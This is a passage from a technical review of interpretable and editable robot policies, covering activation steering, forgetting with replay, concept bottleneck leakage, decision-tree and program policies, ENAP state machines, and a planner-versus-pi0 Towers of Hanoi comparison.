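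Grant and colleagues describe a related result by Swann and colleagues (2026), who used sparse-autoencoder features to steer which object π0.5 chose on a real robot when the instruction was empty. Grant and colleagues also note that steering one feature in such experiments cannot show whether it represents an object or the object's usual location, because the two vary together during training.

Steering a model too strongly can make it fail its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a strong fixed intervention on height reduced X-VLA's success rate from 71.4 to 27.4 per cent, and one on speed reduced it to 1.8 per cent. In one task, putting a cup in a microwave, the robot lifted the cup too high, hit things and dropped it. A feedback controller, which adjusts the intervention as the robot moves, kept success at 71 per cent for height and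 72.5 per cent for speed, but it changed height slightly less than the fixed intervention did.

The best place to intervene is also uncertain. *DiMaS* (2026) changed π0.5's speed most cleanly by intervening in late layers, which largely preserved task success. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that a shift of fixed size had less effect in the later layers of two related models, perhaps because activations are larger there. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents its steering of OpenVLA-OFT as a proof of concept and leaves open which internal representation suits both probing and steering.

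### Forgetting when a policy learns new tasks

Engineers usually teach a robot a new task by fine-tuning its network on demonstrations. Training on the new demonstrations alone does nothing to preserve old skills, and the network can lose them quickly, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes some of the old demonstrations into the new training data.

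In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught π0.5 two series of five tasks on real robot arms, including stacking, hanging and folding clothes. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100 by how many steps the robot completed. The table gives the average score over all five tasks at the end of training.

| Training | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
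|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After learning the five one-armed tasks in sequence without replay, the policy scored 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second. Replay prevented this forgetting and did better than training on all the tasks together with the same amount of computing. A store of 2 per cent of the recordings, or about ten demonstrations per one-armed task, was enough to prevent forgetting on average. But when only 5 per cent of the training batches came from the store, old tasks lost about 21 points.

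Two other papers from 2026 have more optimistic titles. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0 and GR00T N1.5, on simulated LIBERO tasks. With a fifth of the old data kept for replay, GR00T's success rate on earlier tasks fell by under 3 percentage points on average, and π0's rose slightly. Small policies trained from scratch lost between 13 and 25 points. With 2 per cent of the old data, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50. The VLAs' resistance to forgetting depended on replay, and without it they lost between 56 and 76 points in the two groups of tasks tested.

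Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found little forgetting without replay, but they used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT learned simulated tasks one after another. Its average success on earlier tasks fell by no more than about 1 point in any of three groups of tasks, and in one group it rose by 2.4 points. The policy also became slightly better at tasks it had not practised.

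Their recipe includes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains only a correction made from two thin matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, *B* could have 32 columns and *A* could have 32 rows. Training then adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of a million.

Hu and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time. When they trained on demonstrations instead of rewards, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Without LoRA, it rose to 40.9. With a small network, forgetting was 11.4 points and the final success rate was only 13 per cent. One explanation for the first result is that reinforcement learning strengthens actions the policy has already tried, so its behaviour changes gradually. Training on demonstrations pushes the policy towards the recorded action, however unlikely the policy was to choose it before.

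LoRA's benefit may not come only from the correction's small size. With a much larger correction (rank 512), the policy still lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. The changes then had an average of 303 independent directions per layer, close to the 325 for full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning spread its changes much less evenly, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a few heavily rewritten layers cause most of the forgetting.

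Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting because the simulated tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. The three studies nevertheless agree that training on new demonstrations alone makes a VLA forget badly, and they differ mainly in what they add. Reinforcement learning may be hard to use on a physical robot because the policy must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success, and because it can require many practice episodes. Hu and colleagues mention 50,000, which would take one robot almost five weeks at a minute each.

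To make even a small correction with replay, the engineer has to keep examples of everything that should stay the same. Replay also preserves whatever behavior the old demonstrations show, so the owner who wants soup in the cupboard would first have to remove the recordings that show it going into the basket.

### Skills that remain but do not show

A policy that fails at an old task may still contain much of the skill. In the study of π0 and GR00T, the researchers took the image-and-text part of π0 after it had learned a further task and retrained the policy on the task it had forgotten. The policy regained its best performance in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps. A small policy trained from scratch needed between a third of its original number of steps and almost twice that number to relearn a task.

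They also swapped parts between versions of π0 saved before and after it learned the new task. Using the newer image-and-text part reduced performance on the old task more than using the newer action part. The action part may still be able to produce the old movement but no longer receive the signals it learned to respond to. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes forgetting to a gradual drift in how images, instructions and actions correspond.

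In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that retraining only the last layer of a network can greatly reduce its reliance on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the answer in the original training data. The retraining uses balanced data in which the cue no longer correlates with the answer.

The two-weight model from the discussion of training error shows why retraining only the last layer can be enough. Its weights, 0.1 for the intended feature and 0.3 for the surface cue, can stand for the last layer of a larger network. Retraining them on data where half the examples have their cue flipped moves them to 1 and 0. This removes the shortcut because the earlier layers already supplied the intended feature.

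If the earlier layers had discarded that feature, no choice of last-layer weights could bring it back. A successful repair therefore shows that the network had learned the feature and was giving it too little weight. But in the simplified networks that Shah and colleagues analysed, training left the weights on the complex feature close to their starting values, so replacing the last layer might help little. The repair also requires knowing which cue is misleading and collecting examples that break the correlation.

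This evidence weakens the claim that a learned model is hard to update. Some faults lie in how a network uses what it has learned, and a small amount of suitable data can correct them. The correction isn't local in Penkov's sense, however, because a new last layer can change the response to every input.

### Revising an explicit rule

Suppose a robot stores the rule "food goes in the basket" and the fact "the basket is on the table", and a planner works out its movements from these. If the owner changes the fact to "the basket is on the floor", the next plan for soup, bread or tomato sauce will end at the basket on the floor. The planner derives such consequences again each time, which the edited language models did not do, so nobody has to find them or collect examples of them. The owner can also undo the change exactly by restoring the old fact.

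However, rules can conflict. If the owner adds "glass stays out of the basket", a glass jar of sauce falls under both rules, and the robot can't obey both. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a practical system needs priorities or exceptions. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs that could conflict. Most pairs will never apply to the same object, but someone has to find the ones that do.

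Even a simple contradiction may not show which statement to change. From "the soup is in the basket" and "the basket is in the cupboard", a robot can infer that the soup is in the cupboard. If it looks there and finds no soup, at least one of the two statements is false, but logic alone does not determine which. The robot must also find and withdraw any stored conclusions that depend on the false statement.

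Correcting a readable part does not always improve the whole system, either. In the puddle task that Karkus and colleagues used, the module has a false rule about how far the robot moves. If the true rule replaced it, the planner would be unable to find the safe route.

A program can search for conflicts between explicit rules. But when a later weight edit damages an earlier one, as happened with MEMIT, nothing in the network marks the damage, and engineers find it only by retesting the old facts. Rules, however, help only with what their vocabulary covers. If an owner dislikes how hard the robot grips a mug, there may be no rule about grip to change, whereas a few demonstrations might be enough to fine-tune a learned policy.

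## Trials of policies built from concepts, programs and state machines

Engineers can build a policy from parts that people can read, instead of trying to read or repair a finished network. They can have it choose actions based on named quantities, or write it as a program, a decision tree, or a state machine, which has a few stages and rules for moving between them. These policies still learn from data, so they can also learn shortcuts, but a person may be able to spot and remove the shortcuts.

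### Acting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first turns the input *x* into a list of named quantities, *c* = *g*(*x*), such as the position and colour of each object. The second computes the output from this list alone, *y* = *f*(*c*). A person can read the list, change an entry and see how the output changes.

Researchers have mostly used such models to classify images. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted them to Atari games. Their agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties. Fixed functions then compute quantities such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses an action from these quantities, then convert the network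 into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right if the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

SCoBots scored about as well as or better than image-based agents in all nine games tested. However, the researchers had helped the SCoBots by removing concepts they considered unimportant and adding extra rewards in some games.

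In Pong, the researchers read the tree of an agent trained without this help and found that the agent moved its paddle according to the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

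To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual. The scores of both SCoBots and image-based agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the image-based agents had shown no sign of the problem, because they highlighted the ball too.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. To make this repair, someone first had to recognise that following the opponent was a mistake.

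Reading an agent's decisions can also expose a badly chosen reward. In Kangaroo, agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys because this earned more points than climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. With an added reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level.

These results depend on having the right concepts. The researchers read the objects from the game's memory, almost without error. They also simulated a less accurate detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. With this detector, a version of the agent that kept its network instead of a tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. But the list of objects cannot describe the maze in Ms Pacman. The relations also matter more to a tree than to a network, because a network can work out a distance from two positions. Without the relations,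 the tree-based agents did worse in six games, while the network-based ones did much worse in only one.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A robot has no game memory to read concepts from, so a network has to estimate them from images. These estimates can carry information other than the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage.

Suppose a robot's concept layer scores "the cup is on the table" from 0 to 1, and people read any score above 0.5 as true. After training, the score might be 0.91 when the camera is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. Both scores correctly indicate that the cup is on the table, but the rest of the policy can use a threshold of 0.94 to tell the camera positions apart and act differently for each.

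*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind of leakage using mutual information. Let *C* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* the model's estimate and *Y* the correct output. The concept leaks information about the task if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

For example, choosing among four equally common actions takes two bits of information. A true-or-false concept can provide at most one bit, but a score with four distinguishable levels can provide two.

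Concepts that a model predicts accurately can still leak, meaning that they also carry information about something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it classify a person as male. Leakage like this is hard to notice because it does not make the model's answers worse. One test is to keep only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer and measure how well the model can still predict the answer.

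*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the use of scores instead of yes-or-no values. It also describes three ways to train the two parts of the model. The second part can learn from the true concepts or from the first part's estimates, or both parts can train together. Joint training lets errors in the final answer change the concept scores, so it can reward the first part for passing on a useful cue.

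Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the camera signal in the cup example, but it also removes useful detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models that round scores this way. Some designs instead let extra information bypass the concepts, and removing this bypass can make their answers much worse.

Leakage also makes a model harder to correct. If someone changes the cup score from 0.91 to 1, the rest of the policy may respond as if the camera had moved.

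*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, using one training run for each. The basic concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and two extensions of it, CEM and ProbCBM, scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not show that the concepts explain the output.

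Measurements of leakage are still uncertain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to compute it. All these studies of leakage concern classifiers, so they do not show how much leakage would affect a robot policy. The Pong shortcut did not involve leakage, because the agent relied on the opponent's position, a concept that meant exactly what its name suggested.

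### Decision trees that imitate networks

Gradient descent cannot train an ordinary decision tree, because a small change to a threshold either leaves the output unchanged, as it usually does, or switches it to another action. Researchers therefore often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its decisions.

Delfosse and colleagues used VIPER, a method Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It builds on DAgger and uses the network as the expert that labels the situations the tree reaches.

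VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward to expect after action *a* in situation *s* if the network then takes over, and let π\*(*s*) be the network's own choice. The weight is

*Q*(*s*, π\*(*s*)) − min_*a* *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle, and the expected reward is 1 for the right move and −1 for the wrong one. The weight of this situation is the difference, 2. If the ball is far away and the expected rewards are 0.50 and 0.45, the weight is 0.05. The first situation counts 40 times as much, so a small tree will use its few questions on situations where the choice of move matters most.

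A tree's simple structure also lets researchers prove properties of its behaviour. For a simplified version of Pong, the researchers translated the tree and the rules of the game into logical formulas, then used an automated solver to check whether the ball would always return to the top half of the screen. The solver found a case near the edge where the paddle missed. After a correction, it proved that the ball would never get past the paddle.

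However, a tree that imitates a network faithfully also copies its shortcuts. It is readable only if it is small and its inputs have names. A tree with up to ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endings, and few people could check them all. In the Atari tests by Blüml and colleagues, the object-based trees still failed after many changes to the gameplay.

### Searching for a program

A program can express more than a tree, for example by doing arithmetic or repeating a step. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, describe a program for a simulated racing car. It chooses a target for the engine speed, 0.44 if the car is very close to the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If *e* is the difference between the target and the current reading, the program sets the accelerator to

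3.97*e* + 0.01 × (sum of recent values of *e*) + 48.79 × (latest change in *e*)

An engineer who wants a slower car can see that the two targets are the numbers to reduce.

The search method for such programs, NDPS, also begins with a trained network. It lists possible program structures and chooses the numbers in each so that the program's actions match the network's. It then improves the best candidate based on both this match and the reward. LEAPS instead learns to represent programs as lists of numbers, so that similar lists produce similar behaviour, and then searches among those lists.

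Penkov developed the π-machine, a method that needs only a recording of what an agent observed and did. It starts with an empty program and repeatedly makes the most promising candidate slightly more complex. It uses gradients to find the part that most affects the error and replaces that part with a small calculation, such as an addition. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers in each new candidate.

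A search algorithm called A\* decides which candidate to extend next. It picks the one with the lowest total of

error + 10 × depth + 5 × free numbers + 1 × variables

where depth is the number of levels of nested calculations. A change that adds one level and one free number must therefore reduce the error by more than 15 to be worthwhile.

The π-machine recovered the equations of motion of a pendulum from simulated data in 18 rounds of search, and those of an oscillator in 146. It also found a program for each of 300 demonstrations of building a tower from cubes, taking about 27 seconds on average. One program represented "above" as a fixed offset from another cube's position, which a person could read and change.

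Penkov also used the method to explain a DQN agent that had learned Pong from images. The resulting program moves the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball, with slight damping. The program averaged 11.1 over 100 games, compared with 18.9 for the network and 9.3 for human players. Penkov attributes the gap between the program and the network to information that his hand-specified object detectors missed.

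This explanation conflicts with Delfosse and colleagues' finding that the agent follows the opponent's paddle. The two studies used different agents, so both explanations could be right. But Delfosse and colleagues also tested DQN agents, whose performance collapsed too when the opponent was invisible. Penkov fitted his program to an ordinary game, in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height. A program that follows the ball would fit that recording well even if the network was following the opponent. So a readable program can predict a network's actions and still be the wrong explanation for them.

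The π-machine's programs cannot contain "if" statements or store anything from one step to the next, and a person has to supply the symbols. Penkov's thesis also studies the reverse problem, in which a person supplies the program and a network learns to recognise the symbols used in it. He left open how to learn the program and the symbols together.

### Whether programs generalise better than networks

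Several studies had found that programs worked in unfamiliar situations where networks failed. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons but changed how they trained the networks, and much of the difference disappeared.

They began with the racing simulator. In the original study, the networks drove faster than the programs on the training tracks but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

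*V* (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |*d*|)

where *V* is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and *d* is its distance from the centre. The original study used β = 1, and they changed it to 0.5. If the car is pointing straight along the track, driving faster then increases the reward only when *d* is below 0.5, instead of below 1.

With this change, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Of these, 76 per cent also completed one new track and 69 per cent completed another. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four also completed both new tracks. They also lapped the harder training track faster than the program did, in 2 minutes 24 seconds compared with 2 minutes 38 seconds. The change therefore helped networks to generalise, although most networks did not learn to complete their training track.

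The second comparison used Karel, a set of tasks where an agent moves around a grid. The programs could check only the squares near the agent, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, along with its previous action. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect, first on the small training grids and then on grids of 100 by 100 squares.

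| Task | LEAPS programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

A network with a local view can learn a rule such as "follow the wall on the right", which works in a maze of any size. Giving the network its previous action helps because the same surroundings can require different moves, depending on whether the agent is going up or down the stairs. De Haan and colleagues found that policies trained to copy demonstrations did worse when given the previous action. In Karel, by contrast, the agent learns from rewards, and it would not be rewarded for simply repeating its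 last move.

These results suggest that the programs generalised well partly because their designers limited what the programs could observe. The same limit can help a network generalise, but it does not make the network readable. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to be easier to understand and verify, though they did not measure this.

To find a task where programs would have a real advantage, they also proposed finding a path through a maze with few walls. Following a wall no longer works there, and the agent has to remember where it has been. A network with memory scored only 0.09 on the training mazes and 0.11 on larger ones. A system that uses a language model to write programs produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all nearby squares before more distant ones, and scored 1.00 on both.

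The comparison is uneven because the program could jump between distant squares while searching. The program also came from a single run of the system, and the language model's training data probably included many examples of breadth-first search. The result shows that a suitable program generalises to mazes of any size, but not that a system could learn this program from the mazes alone.

### A state machine that people can edit

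Some tasks consist of stages that repeat. Inala and colleagues (2020) trained state machines to drive a car out of a tight parking space. The car moves forwards and to the left until it is close to the car in front, then backwards and to the right until it is close to the car behind. It repeats these two stages until it can get out, and then straightens up.

This policy is easy to change. When the researchers increased the steering angle in the first stage and let the car get closer to its neighbours before changing direction, it left the space sooner. A solver that checked the original policy for safety found that the car could hit the one in front if its motion differed somewhat from the model. Making the car change direction earlier fixed this. Each change involved only a few numbers, though a person still had to choose between speed and a margin of safety.

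Learning such a machine is harder. When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking experiment, only 2 of 30 state machines could leave the space from all 100 starting positions tested, but those two also passed all 100 tests with tighter spaces. Six of 15 DQN networks passed every training test, but none passed every test with tighter spaces. On average, the state machines' success rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent, and the networks' fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The state machines' drop was proportionally much smaller, but the networks still did slightly better in the tighter spaces.

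### How ENAP finds stages in demonstrations

The parking policy receives a few named measurements, such as the distance to each neighbouring car. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, by Pan, Luo and colleagues, presents ENAP, a method that builds a state machine from camera images and robot movements without anyone labelling the stages.

First, a network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar lists. Each group becomes a symbol. The algorithm determines the number of groups automatically.

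The current symbol alone may not identify the stage, because a gripper can look much the same before and after releasing an object. A second network therefore summarises the history of symbols and actions. It learns to predict the next action and symbol, and to produce similar consecutive summaries while the symbol stays the same and different ones when the symbol changes.

ENAP then groups these histories into states, using an extension of an algorithm called L\*. The original algorithm puts two histories in the same state if they lead to the same results whatever happens next. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), the preprint of the same work, illustrates this with a machine that accepts a sequence of letters only if it contains an even number of *a*s and an even number of *b*s. The machine rejects both "a" and "b", but they lead to different states, because adding an "a" to each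 produces "aa", which it accepts, and "ba", which it rejects. Further tests of this kind reveal four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts.

L\* normally queries a teacher about what would happen after any sequence it chooses. A set of robot demonstrations cannot be queried this way, so ENAP looks up what happened after similar histories in the recordings. If the next history is not similar enough to any known state, it becomes a new state. For each transition between states, ENAP records how often it occurred and the average action. It then checks the state machine against test demonstrations and adds states where the machine cannot account for them. Finally, it merges states that belong to the same stable stage.

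The average action is too coarse for precise work, so a third network learns a correction:

*a* = *a*_base + *r*(*q*, *z*, *a*_base)

Here *a* is the robot's action, *a*_base is the average action for the transition, *q* is the current state, *z* is the encoded observation and *r* is the correction network. When ENAP learns from demonstrations alone, it alternates between rebuilding the state machine and training the correction network and the observation encoder together.

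### ENAP's results by task

Pan and colleagues report that ENAP outperforms VLAs by up to 27 per cent when data are scarce. They also claim a gain of at least 8 percentage points, but their results for individual tasks vary more widely than one would expect from these figures. The table compares ENAP with the best VLA they tested on each task. FLOWER and MDT are policies they used for longer tasks.

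| Task | Best VLA tested | VLA success, per cent | ENAP success, per cent | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes, simulated | π0 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 2.6 |
| Insert a peg, simulated | π0 | 51.6 | 63.2 | 11.6 |
| Five steps in a fixed order, simulated | FLOWER | 90.6 | 96.8 | 6.2 |
| Five steps with subgoals, simulated | MDT | 21.9 | 28.2 | 6.3 |
| Stack Lego bricks, real robot | π0.5 | 58.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 |
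| Sort coloured cans, real robot | π0.5 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 17.6 |
| Move a clothes hanger, real robot | π0.5 | 64.7 | 94.1 | 29.4 |

The largest gains are on the real robot, where the researchers collected only about 25 demonstrations per task. But the percentages suggest that they ran just 17 trials per task. If so, a gain of 29.4 points means five more successes.

In the cube and peg tasks, with about 400 demonstrations each, a conventional policy with 46 million parameters did about as well as π0, which has over three billion. A large pretrained model may therefore have little advantage in learning one narrow task. ENAP learns a separate state machine for each task, and Pan and colleagues have not yet extended it to many tasks or different robots. For the two five-step tasks, they built it on FLOWER's internal representations, so those results show that a state machine can also improve a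 VLA instead of replacing it.

### How readable the machine is

A person can partly predict what the robot will do by looking at an ENAP diagram. In the Lego task, the diagram has a loop at the alignment stage, and the robot did repeat this stage when the brick was not in position. This behaviour would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

The names of the stages are less reliable. A GPT language model generated labels such as "Hold" from representative examples of the clusters. The robot does not use these labels, so its success at the task does not show that they are right. Pan and colleagues assess their state machines with six measures, including success rate and how different the stages look, but none of them tests whether a person can predict what the robot will do from the labels.

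The correction network also makes some of the important decisions. In the Lego task, the machine reaches a state from which it can follow either of two paths, depending on where the brick started. The diagram shows this choice, but the correction network effectively makes it, because the network's action changes what the robot observes next, and that observation determines the path. An engineer would have to study the network to find out why the robot took one path.

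The formula sets no limit on the size of the correction. If the machine's average action is to move two centimetres left and the correction is five centimetres right, the robot moves three centimetres right. In the peg task, the average actions of the best-performing version's machine matched the demonstrations relatively poorly. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine captured a general intention without memorising details. The poor match also means that the machine alone describes the robot's movements less exactly.

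The stages depend on the method as well as the task. Different image networks produced different machines for the same peg task, and the results are sensitive to settings such as how similar two histories must be to count as the same state. For the diagrams, the researchers regrouped the observations with another clustering algorithm to remove noise, so the machine shown in them may differ from the one that controlled the robot.

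A surface cue can also affect the stages. When the Lego brick could start in six positions, ENAP grouped them into three paths, and some positions in the same group lay along the camera's line of sight. Pan and colleagues regard this as an efficient simplification, because the robot can handle those positions in similar ways. But the grouping may also depend on the camera's position, and moving the camera would be a simple test.

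Editing an ENAP machine would probably be harder than editing the parking policy, because the correction network learns to work with particular states and average actions. If an engineer changed one of those actions, the network might cancel the change or add the wrong correction, so the engineer would have to retrain the network and retest the robot.

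## Trials of explicit planners and world models above learned skills

In ENAP, the correction network can override the movement that the state machine proposes. Planner-based systems separate choosing actions from producing movements more strictly. Learned skills such as "pick up" and "place" produce the movements, and an explicit model specifies when each skill applies and what it changes. A symbolic planner searches this model for a sequence of skills that leads to the goal.

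### An operator for moving a block

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one, using a middle platform along the way. Only one block can move at a time, and a larger block can't sit on a smaller one. A planner describes the scene with predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "block 1 is on block 2". An operator describes one kind of action using these predicates. Many planners read operators in a standard notation called PDDL.

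| Part of the operator | Move *b* from *x* to *y* |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | *b* is on *x*; nothing is on *b*; nothing is on *y*; *b* is smaller than *y* |
| Facts it adds | *b* is on *y*; nothing is on *x* |
| Facts it removes | *b* is on *x*; nothing is on *y* |
| Skill it calls | Pick up *b* and place it on *y* |

The letters can stand for any block or platform, and a platform counts as larger than every block. If *s* is the set of facts that are true now and includes all the preconditions, the planner predicts that the next set will be

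*s*′ = (*s* without the removed facts) + the added facts

With three blocks, only the smallest can move at first. Moving it to the right platform clears the second block, which can then move. There are only 27 legal arrangements to search, and the shortest plan has seven moves. With four blocks, the same operator gives a plan of fifteen moves.

If an engineer deletes the precondition "*b* is smaller than *y*", the next plan takes five moves with three blocks and seven with four, because the robot can now stack the smaller blocks in reverse order in the middle while it moves the largest. Every later plan follows the new rule without anyone recording new demonstrations. The skills still limit what the change can achieve, because the new plans put large blocks on small ones, and the robot may drop them if its skills were never trained to do this.

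### A planner against a VLA

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a system of this kind with the VLA π0 on a simulated arm playing the Towers of Hanoi. They fine-tuned two versions of π0. One received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" throughout the game. The other received the steps of a correct plan as separate commands, such as "Pick the blue block", and got each new command only after completing the previous one.

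Each version of π0 trained on 300 recordings. Half were complete games with three blocks, and half started from random legal arrangements. The planner-based system trained on 50 recordings, each showing a single stacking move rather than a complete game. It used them to learn its operators and a separate neural network for each skill.

However, its recordings also came with labels, assigned by a person, that linked them into a graph of high-level states and feasible moves. A program merged equivalent states in the graph, and a solver then found predicates and operators that explained the graph. Duggan and colleagues correctly point out that nobody wrote the rules by hand, but the graph already showed which moves were feasible, while π0 had to learn this from images and movements. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the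 method, also assumes a list of the objects involved and an "oracle" that selects what each skill needs to observe.

| Measure | Planner-based system | π0, one command | π0, planner's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success (per cent) | 99.0 | 87.0 | 59.6 |
| Three blocks, success (per cent) | 95.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Three blocks, average progress (per cent) | 97.3 | 49.6 | 23.9 |
| Four blocks, success (per cent) | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
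| Four blocks, average progress (per cent) | 84.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Training time | 34 min | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

No system had trained on four blocks. Fine-tuning π0 took 19 kilowatt-hours, about 80 times as much energy as training the planner-based system, which took about 0.25 kilowatt-hours. The π0 figure excludes the energy used for its original training, which is shared among many users.

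The three-block results reflect differences in movement more than differences in planning. A game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, the planner-based system would finish 0.99⁷, or 93 per cent, of its games. π0 would finish 0.87⁷, or 38 per cent, with one command and 0.596⁷, or 3 per cent, with the planner's commands. These figures are close to the actual results of 95, 34 and 0 per cent. Duggan and colleagues also found that π0 failed mainly because it could not reach its targets accurately. With the planner's commands, π0 had a correct plan, so better planning cannot explain why it finished no games while the planner-based system finished 95 per cent.

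The planner-based system's skills had an easier task than π0. An object detector estimated the blocks' positions from the same two cameras that π0 used. Each skill received only the positions of the relevant blocks, measured from the gripper, so it could not depend on the background or on a block's absolute position. Restricting the input this way removes surface cues even without a planner.

Planning mattered more with four blocks. At π0's success rate for single moves, it would be expected to complete all fifteen moves in about 12 per cent of games, but it won none. Both versions appeared to repeat the three-block game, in which the top block first goes to the right, although with four blocks it should go to the middle. Even when instructed to use the middle platform, the planner-guided version carried the block towards the right one. It completed this step only when it accidentally dropped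 the block over the middle platform. It seems to have followed a shortcut based on the sight of a full tower instead of the command.

### How far the puzzle favours the planner

The Towers of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well. Its rules are short and complete, each block has its own colour, and only the robot moves anything. A kitchen meets none of these conditions. Duggan and colleagues recommend the approach for work with explicit procedures, such as industrial assembly, and do not claim that it would perform best on every task.

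The comparison may also understate what a VLA can do. Duggan and colleagues tested only one, π0, which has since had several successors. The fine-tuning software also converted the recorded actions as if they were absolute positions, although they were already relative movements. Duggan and colleagues kept this default setting and report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

They also asked three vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, to plan the game from pictures of the start and the goal. GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 42 of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the other eight. The other two models, which are much smaller, never wrote a valid plan. Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable planners, but GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may do better. By contrast, any plan a classical planner produces is valid according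 to its own model, although that model can be wrong.

### Where the symbols come from

A planner's symbols have to correspond to something the robot can sense. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the symbol grounding problem. Traditionally, engineers write the symbols by hand and build a detector or a controller for each one. Precise symbols reduce the training data needed and let engineers check a plan against a formal safety rule such as "avoid the red room", but they also limit what the robot can represent.

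A robot can instead learn symbolic rules from demonstrations, as in the Hanoi experiment. In *Learning Symbolic Task Representation from a Human-Led Demonstration*, Buoncompagni and Mastrogiovanni (2024) tried to do this from a single demonstration of a person assembling a table. Their system describes each scene in terms such as "at least two cups in front of a glass" and arranges the descriptions in a graph that a person can read.

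Buoncompagni and Mastrogiovanni's earlier algorithm overfitted even though everything it stored was explicit, because it could store every scene it saw, including irrelevant steps. It also handled noise and large scenes poorly. A person could correct it by talking to the robot, but this took a lot of effort. The newer version scores each stored scene and removes those with low scores. Buoncompagni and Mastrogiovanni describe the results as preliminary, and they assume that a separate perception system supplies the basic symbols.

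### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

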